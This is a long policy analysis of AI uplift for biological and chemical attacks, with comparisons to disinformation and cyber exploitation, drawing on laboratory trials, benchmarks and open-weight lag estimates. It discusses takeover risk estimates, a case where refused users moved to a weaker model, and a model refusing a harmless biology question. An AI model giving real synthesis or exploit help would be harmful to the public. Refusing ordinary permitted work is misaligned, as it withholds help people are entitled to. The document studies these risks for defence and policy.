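A biological or chemical attack has roughly five stages. The attacker plans the attack, acquires materials and equipment, makes a first small amount of the agent in the laboratory, produces enough to cause harm, and releases it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review the evidence in a similar sequence and conclude that AI mainly helps with the digital parts.

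Planning is mostly reading and reasoning, so a model can contribute directly. Acquisition depends as much on money and suppliers' checks as on knowledge. Laboratory work and production rely most on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Release also needs practical knowledge, but none of the trials below tests this stage.

Tacit knowledge includes muscle memory, judgement that an expert could write down but hasn't, and knowledge held by a team rather than by any one member. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people treat all of this as a single large barrier, although parts of it are easy to learn. They work at SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that helped to test gpt-oss, and estimate learning times from their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience.

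| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year to engineer living organisms. But most of those people had teachers, and the learning times are estimates. The largest laboratory trial gives some idea of how far beginners get without teachers.

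### What novices achieved in the laboratory

The main measure in Active Site's eight-week trial of 153 novices was whether a person completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

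If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times that in the internet group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Active Site also published the results for each task.

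| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the model group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was wider (80% against 63%) and significant. But people who keep attending are not a random selection, so this comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everyone.

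The overall result depends on very few people. In the model group, 12 people completed the DNA assembly and about 14 produced the virus, but only four did both. Good or bad luck for one or two participants could have changed which group did better.

Models had a clearer effect on how far people got. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last one in the DNA assembly. Depending on the task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped people progress. They also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it suggests that mid-2025 models gave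 beginners a modest benefit at most.

Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the beginners' ability and the models' help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. This estimate is informed opinion, but little else connects a trial result to a change in risk.

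The cell-growing task partly supports Jia's argument. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, yet more than half the beginners met the standard even without AI. But about 94% of participants failed to combine that skill with the other two. A real attacker would also have to handle something dangerous, produce enough of it and release it, though they could take far longer than the 156 hours that participants had.

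### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller trial with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT's o1 model. They each tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. The final difference was therefore one person. Staff had helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also describes the task as too easy to separate the groups well. The result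 is consistent with either some uplift or none.

The staff's observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In earlier practice sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed not to make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

### Novices at a computer

Early computer-based studies found that AI helped little. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement, and a RAND exercise in which AI did not significantly change how workable people's attack plans were.

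The later study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio found a large gain in accuracy. The fourfold gain that Zhang, Knight and their team reported is a ratio of odds (4.16), where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold.

Novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without models and 22% for virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens, the figures were 41%, 10% and 31%. Experts stayed ahead on a molecular biology test, by 33% to 25%. The novice scores on these written tests come only from the ten participants without a science background, which is a very small group. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The comparison therefore shows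 that a beginner with a model can match an unaided expert on written tests, but an expert with the same model might well score higher than either.

About 90% of the participants who used the models gave no sign that safeguards made it hard to get information that could also be used for harm. Zhang and colleagues studied models from mid-2025 or earlier, and some providers have tightened their filters since.

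### Why written and hands-on results diverge

One test in the Scale AI study suggests part of the answer. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had been given the scientific paper behind the task, which Zhang and colleagues think removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of that advantage comes from finding and explaining information quickly, and people in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to find it themselves.

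Text is also a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

Some of the failures did not come from a lack of manual skill. Choosing which pieces of DNA to combine is a computer task that models should have been good at, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of the time often gave bad advice, especially when the question was vague. Better models can remove this cause of failure even if users' manual skill doesn't improve, so the trial's result is a weak basis for predicting what later models will do.

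Beginners also have trouble recognising bad advice. In the Scale AI study, people with access to models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. A mistake that would lose one mark in a written test can ruin several days' work in a laboratory. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, people in the model group came to find the models less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

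Professional scientists face a similar gap, so inexperience explains only part of it. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### What newer models can do

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Most of the newer evidence comes from testing the models on their own. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. Novices would probably gain more from these models, but nobody has measured how much more.

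The remaining weakness is judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five leading models on the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, each cut off just before an important decision. The models had to choose the next step, and the testers compared their choices with what the laboratory had done. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right one to run next. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced user might supply that hint without thinking, but a novice would not know that the model needed one.

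In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, models similarly did well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse when they had to judge which approach an expert would consider best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

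Developers publish further results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial with biologists who had doctoral-level training. Plans written with a model's help scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those written with the internet alone, and the difference was significant. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The trial shows a clear benefit to trained people in written work, the stage where models were already known to help most.

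*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of OpenAI's tests of the model's more advanced abilities. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it has to invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project, involving three harmless organisms, it can carry out alone. These tests measure the model's own ability as a researcher, so they cannot show whether a beginner could make use of that ability.

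Robots could eventually make manual skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe experiments where an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Another AI-controlled system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Few lone attackers have such machines, and someone still has to supply and maintain them. But an organised group could buy equipment more easily than it could train staff, and the laboratory trial did not test what a model would add for a group with such equipment.

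### Open-weight models in biology

Neither laboratory trial used an open-weight model. Participants at Active Site could choose only from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the biology filters switched off. The results still offer some guidance about open-weight models, because o3 was one of the available models, and OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss had scored about the same as o3 on average across the four biology tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio. A novice with the best open-weight model of late 2025 would therefore probably have done about as well as the participants who were given models. There is no comparable evidence for the open-weight models of late 2026.

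A small comparison from September 2026 suggests that open-weight models are good at explaining laboratory science. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on a harmless question about preparing patient samples for DNA analysis. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The comparison used one question and one judge, so the order of the models means little, but open-weight models are probably not far behind in general.

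The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused the same question on biosecurity grounds. Such refusals inconvenience legitimate researchers. They also raise the marginal risk of an open-weight model that answers, even if it is no better at biology than the hosted models.

Open-weight models may be weaker with images than the Claude and GPT models, which did better on tasks about staining and imaging in *BenchBench-Protocol*. This matters for beginners, who may be able to photograph a failed experiment but not describe it.

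Specialised AI tools that design proteins or stretches of DNA are a separate source of risk from chatbots, and many are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Researchers have used one family of such tools to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown that it works.

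These tools have mostly been useful to specialists, because running them and interpreting the results takes training. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can take the first steps in operating the tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts could use agents to try out far more designs. A developer who tests an open-weight model only by asking it questions would miss this risk, which depends on what the model can do when connected to tools that are already available.

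### Chemical agents

There is much less evidence on chemical agents. No published trial compares how well people carry out chemical synthesis with and without a language model, and Active Site lists such a trial only as a possible extension of its work. The public evidence consists mostly of demonstrations by specialists.

Chan and colleagues describe three examples. Two research systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, combined GPT-4 with chemistry software and automated equipment to plan and carry out reactions. In the third example, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery AI system, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, some known and some new. The first two show that a model can control a well-equipped laboratory set up by experts. The third covers only planning, since a list of molecules does not show that anybody could make them. None of these examples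 measures what a non-expert could do.

Results from biology are a poor substitute for evidence about chemical agents. Living agents can multiply, but someone has to manufacture every gram of a chemical agent, so production is a larger part of the work. The manual skills also differ, since learning to keep cells alive does not teach someone to run a chemical reaction safely. Models might therefore help more with chemistry than with biology, or they might help less.

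Governments may know more than the public does. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says that its chemical and biological team shares findings directly with leading AI companies and allied governments. Developers usually set a joint threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but their public reports give readers a much better basis for judging the biological half than the chemical half.

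### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics of the laboratory trial argue that it tested the wrong people by choosing beginners. When a model gets better at biology, trained users benefit first, because they know what to ask, notice mistakes and can carry out the advice. By the time a beginner succeeds, people with some training may have had dangerous help for years. A developer who waits for evidence that models help beginners would act too late.

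Past attacks support this view. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out chemical attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 attacks by post in the United States. The worrying uses of Claude that Anthropic described in September 2026 also involved scientists. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) recounts five cases of research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In one of them, Claude refused and the group took its request to another model with weaker safeguards. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the cases whether any of this research belonged to a weapons programme.

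Experiments suggest but do not establish that trained people gain more from AI help. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the laboratory trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much models helped with growing cells, but all the participants had so little experience that the trial was unlikely to detect one.

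The main reply is that there are far more novices than trained biologists. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. There would then be 300 potential attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. A trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

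Whether that is plausible depends on how close to zero the novices are. In this invented example, a model multiplies novices' chances by 100 and doubles those of experts:

| | Potential attackers | Chance of success before | Expected successes before | Chance of success after | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 | 0.001% | 0.003 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Experts | 0.2 | 10% | 0.02 | 20% | 0.04 |

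Most of the risk comes from experts before the change and from novices afterwards, so both sides can be right about different periods. Trials with experts give earlier warning while novices almost always fail, but once novices begin to succeed, the number of them matters most. The example assumes that trained and untrained people are equally likely to want to attack, but nobody knows whether they are.

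Experts are also harder to test because they are expensive to recruit and their skills differ widely, which makes it difficult to match two groups of them. Researchers can partly avoid the matching problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with a model and one without. But as of mid-2026, no published trial had measured how much AI helps trained people with hands-on laboratory work.

The most useful group to test may lie between novices and specialists. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. They also far outnumber specialists and fit OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of a novice. Active Site's volunteers came close to this group, since 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but the trial excluded anyone with more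 than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A trial for an open-weight release could recruit biology graduates with basic laboratory skills and give them the fine-tuned model and the public design tools.

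## Comparing the three capabilities

Personalised disinformation is measured in points on an opinion scale, vulnerability discovery in working exploits, and help with dangerous synthesis in completed laboratory tasks. These units can't be converted into one another, but a developer deciding what to withhold still has to compare the three capabilities. Each entry in the table is a judgement based on this evidence.

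| | Personalised disinformation | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Making biological or chemical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | A close election goes the other way | Hospitals, power or payments fail for weeks | A pandemic kills millions |
| Likely users | Many | Many | Very few |
| Remaining bottleneck | Reaching an audience | Writing reliable exploits for new flaws | Laboratory work and production |
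| Evidence for uplift | Strong for persuasion, weak for personalisation | Strong for models working alone, anecdotal for non-experts | Strong on paper, weak in the laboratory, almost absent for chemicals |
| Speed of defence | Fast once someone notices | Weeks for well-maintained software, years for the rest | Years |
| Value to legitimate users | Moderate | Very high | High, but few need the dangerous part |
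| Can the harm be undone? | Partly | Mostly | No |

Of the three capabilities, help with making pathogens has the worst possible outcome, because pathogens spread by themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts them with Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995, which killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A cyberattack on a hospital could also kill people, but staff can usually restore the systems. The worst harm from disinformation would be political.

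Any political campaign, government or fraudster can use persuasion, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the main terrorist uses of AI. Plenty of criminals break into computers for money. Far fewer people want to start an epidemic. Hummel's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) reports that since September 2001 terrorists have experimented only with crude weapons of this kind, none of them very lethal. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy West Point, says terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. A model that made biological weapons cheaper and more reliable could therefore make them more attractive to terrorists.

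Better models will probably remove the bottleneck in cyberattacks first, because writing exploits is a software task. Propagandists still have to reach an audience, though AI-run accounts may eventually do that for them. Dangerous synthesis still takes practical laboratory skill that novices lack, which robots may eventually provide.

There is less evidence about dangerous synthesis than about the other two capabilities. Most of the evidence on how much AI helps novices in the laboratory comes from a single trial with mid-2025 models. Persuasion experiments have involved tens of thousands of people, and testers can check in seconds whether an exploit works.

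A platform can close a fake account the day it finds it. Maintainers can patch a serious flaw within weeks, but some old equipment never gets the update. Biological defence is slowest. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He thinks defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case, while a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly.

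Vulnerability discovery has the most legitimate value of the three because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Health services and charities can use tailored persuasion, but they have other ways to communicate. Biologists gain a great deal from AI models, though few of them need help with pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

Most shifts in opinion fade within months, but the winner of an election stays in office. A company can restore its systems after an attack, although it can't make stolen records secret again. Nobody can reverse a death or recall a virus that has spread.

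### A calculation with invented numbers

If someone supplies the numbers, the formula for added harm can be used to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against a steady flow of break-ins, which the table can't. All the inputs below are invented. The example assumes that the new model attracts no new attackers, so the added harm is the number of attempts, times the rise in the success rate, times the harm per success.

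| | Attempts a year | Rise in success rate | Extra successes a year | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 10,000 | 2% to 3% | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Dangerous synthesis | 5 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.01 | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Disinformation | 1 million people reached | One percentage point more persuaded | 10,000 changed opinions | No agreed price | Unknown |

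The estimated harm from synthesis is 500 times that from cyberattacks, although synthesis adds only one successful attack a century on average. Ranking disinformation against them requires a dollar value for each changed opinion. The 10,000 changed opinions would equal the cyber harm at $2,000 each and the synthesis harm at $1 million each. Even an agreed value wouldn't reflect that the same 10,000 opinions might change the result of one election but not another.

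The synthesis figure is also the least certain. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor.

| Synthesis estimate | Added harm a year | Compared with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | $10 billion | 500 times as large |
| One input divided by 100 | $100 million | 5 times as large |
| One input divided by 500 | $20 million | Equal |
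| One input divided by 1,000 | $10 million | Half as large |

The ranking therefore holds under a hundredfold error but not a thousandfold one. Smaller errors in the inputs could also change it, because they multiply. If all three inputs were eight times too high, the total would be 512 times too high, and cyberattacks would come out slightly worse.

This estimate could be off by a factor of a thousand because the $1 trillion figure assumes a pandemic. An attack with an agent that does not spread from person to person might do $1 billion of damage, which would be enough to reverse the order. The rise in the success rate could also be close to zero if novices still can't do the laboratory work. But $1 trillion would be far too low for a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19.

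The result also changes if the model attracts more attackers. If the number of attempts doubled in both cases, the added harm would be four times as large for cyberattacks, at $80 million, but only two and a half times as large for synthesis, at $25 billion. The gap would therefore narrow from 500 times to about 310.

### Three positions on what to restrict

The narrowest restriction would cover only capabilities that could cause mass casualties, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons. The calculation supports this restriction unless the inputs are badly wrong. Two other reasons for it are that defences are slow and the harm is permanent. It would also leave defenders free to use open-weight models for security work.

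One objection is that it ignores attacks terrorists already know how to carry out. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including plans for bombing cities and striking the electricity grid. Juelich also interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. A provider can try to block such requests on a hosted model. But planning a conventional attack draws on general reasoning and widely available knowledge, so a developer who wanted to keep that ability out of published weights would probably have to withhold the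 whole model.

A broader position, which assumes that the danger is temporary, would also restrict cyber capabilities until defenders have patched the most important software. In August 2026 more than 100 signatories to an open letter warned of a limited period in which to prepare hospitals and other organisations for AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Even some supporters of open weights have become less sure that the risk is small. After a wave of serious flaws known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. But Lambert saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the problem.

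It is hard to decide when patching has caught up. Lambert expects the growth in known flaws to take a long time to level off, and Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws has grown since May. A restriction without a clear end condition could become permanent. Such a restriction would be easier to justify for a model that writes reliable exploits than for one that only helps to find flaws.

The third position is to restrict nothing without proof of marginal risk. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many technology companies signed, comes close to this position. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'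 and that many independent teams will find more weaknesses than a few companies. Amodei agrees that open weights increase competition and customers' control, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The companies in this dispute have commercial interests at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells more chips when there are more models to run. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to hosted models, and cheap open-weight competitors could reduce its profits. But OpenAI and Google signed even though most of their models are closed, so a company's business does not fully predict its position.

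Demanding proof is more reasonable where the first failure would be small. Scott Alexander, a blogger who describes himself as neutral on open weights, takes this view in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open weights, after which governments would act. He also expects AI to make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would be a warning. He notes that at least half of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody.

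Alexander himself raises the main objection, that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no attempt between the two stages. He thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments. But even if governments reacted promptly, it would be too late to restrict model weights that were already public. Waiting for a warning therefore works better for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because defenders can still patch software.

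One intermediate proposal, from *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, would apply stricter conditions as models become more capable, and might eventually limit some weights to verified users. Another, from Amodei, would use mandatory testing to determine whether an open-weight model poses an extra risk. Both need a rule for inconclusive results. Given results like those of the existing biology trials, a regulator that required proof of harm would reach the opposite decision from one that required proof of safety.

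### Greenblatt's argument for tolerating the risk

In mid-2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that open-weight models capable of significantly helping amateurs make biological weapons would lead to about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Yet he concluded that people who worry most about AI systems seizing control from humans should not campaign against releasing such models.

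Greenblatt's estimate of deaths starts from Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks such models would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a larger rise or some chance of a much worse pandemic. Critics object that very few terrorists try to maximise deaths, even though simpler methods already exist. Greenblatt accepts that this lowers the risk substantially, but replies that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough and that one widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have.

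He compares this with a world in which hosted models have good safeguards. If those safeguards are weak, amateurs can get much of the same help without open weights, so publishing the weights adds fewer deaths than he estimates, though the total danger is no smaller. The Government Accountability Office's findings give some reason to doubt the safeguards, but its reported examples were conventional attacks, and safeguards against biological misuse may be stricter.

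Greenblatt then considers whether the ordinary benefits of open weights could justify the deaths. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that cost, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same models only as hosted services. He doubts that they would. The signatories of the July letter would probably disagree, since they expect open weights to lower prices and spread AI throughout the economy. If they are right, a gain of 0.1% is not implausible, but they give no estimate in the letter.

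The larger danger of an AI takeover reverses Greenblatt's conclusion. He puts the chance of one at roughly 30% and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from it and related causes. He counts two benefits of open weights against this danger. Safety researchers outside the large companies can retrain the models, study versions that don't refuse requests, and examine their internal workings. The public also gets a clearer idea of what AI can do, which might help prevent other disasters, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

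With these figures, a small benefit would be enough to break even. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the expected deaths by one part in 16,000. For someone who thinks the danger is 30 times smaller, the required reduction would still be only about one part in 530.

It is less clear that open weights reduce the danger at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they may also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which he considers probably harmful. One critic found little sign that safety researchers were using the full-sized DeepSeek models and saw them working mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep most of the research benefit. Small models also become dangerous later, and filtering biology out of their training data costs less. Greenblatt answers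 that researchers do use some larger models and will use more as the tools improve, but he agrees that the benefit is uncertain. The benefit would also shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to hosted models.

His last premise is that open weights are popular, so opposing them would use up political influence that campaigners could direct at larger dangers. The usual objection is that an early campaign could establish a precedent before more dangerous models arrive. Greenblatt thinks publication would probably be harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without help, and that the biological risks will rise sharply once models can help develop new weapons. He still finds the precedent argument unconvincing because the campaign would use up a lot of influence for a doubtful gain. But a norm against publishing such models would take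 time to build and would have to exist before the first one appeared.

Greenblatt still does not endorse release. He calls publishing such a model a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body makes the decision. He wants developers who go ahead to filter virology out of the training data, test their models seriously and press for better screening of DNA orders.

### Testing the positions against events

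These positions rest on different assumptions about how the first serious attack will happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from the premise that such an attack has occurred and works backwards to the mistakes behind it. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026), Stephen Casper, one of the authors, described the group's expectations. A major event here means a terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects it to involve biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, the risks that AI companies and government institutes already test for. He also expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a leading hosted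 model with poor safeguards.

A biological or chemical attack made possible by an open-weight model would be the clearest evidence for restricting mass-casualty capabilities. If a cyberattack came first, it would support the broader restriction. A conventional bombing planned with a chatbot would support Breaking Defense's view that companies have been focusing on the wrong threats.

Casper's expectation about the type of model is a weaker test because it allows for two different causes. An attack using a poorly protected hosted model would show that safeguards matter, but withholding weights would not have stopped it. Even an attack using an open-weight model would not prove marginal risk by itself. Investigators would have to establish which model the attacker used, what it contributed, and whether an older model would have helped as much.

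The threshold also excludes much of the harm people fear from cyberattacks and disinformation. In the invented example, the model adds 100 successful break-ins a year, but each costs only $200,000, and the criminals behind them would not normally count as terrorists. The number of attacks and the time organisations take to patch their software would be better tests of a cyber restriction. An election changed by disinformation would not count either, unless it also caused physical or financial damage.

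Years without a major biological attack would be only weak evidence about whether publishing the model had raised the risk. With the invented inputs, the chance of a successful attack in any one year is about 0.5% without the model and 1.5% with it. The chance of no successful attack in ten years is therefore about 95% without the model and 86% with it, so a decade without one would be likely even if publication had tripled the risk.

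## How long a withheld capability stays withheld

A developer that withholds a model's weights only delays public access to its capabilities, because someone else may later publish a model that can do the same things. The open-weight lag is the time between a hosted model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates put this lag at about four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The benefit of withholding depends largely on what defenders can finish in that time.

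### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers give open-weight and hosted models the same tests, find a leading hosted model that did about as well as the open-weight one, and count the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and allowed five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

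AISI also used The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps and about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or just be bad at following a long plan. The two results give the July 2026 estimate of a four to seven month lag. In similar tests through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

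The research organisation Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, accordingly puts the lag at six to seven months. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

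### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the dates each group uses. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch appears to count back from October 2026, when it published the comparison. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, so counting between releases would give four to five months, close to AISI's result. Both methods are reasonable. The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out, and it grows until the next one.

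The lag also depends on the skill. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives results from Z.AI's own tests, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) adds GLM-5.2's score for finding flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

By August, open-weight models had caught up at finding flaws but were still well behind at exploiting them. Most of the marginal risk comes from exploits, so a single figure for "cyber" can make open-weight models seem closer to catching up on exploitation than they are.

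In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found the same weakness in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% for progress towards working exploits but never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The best hosted models, with their safeguards switched off, reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

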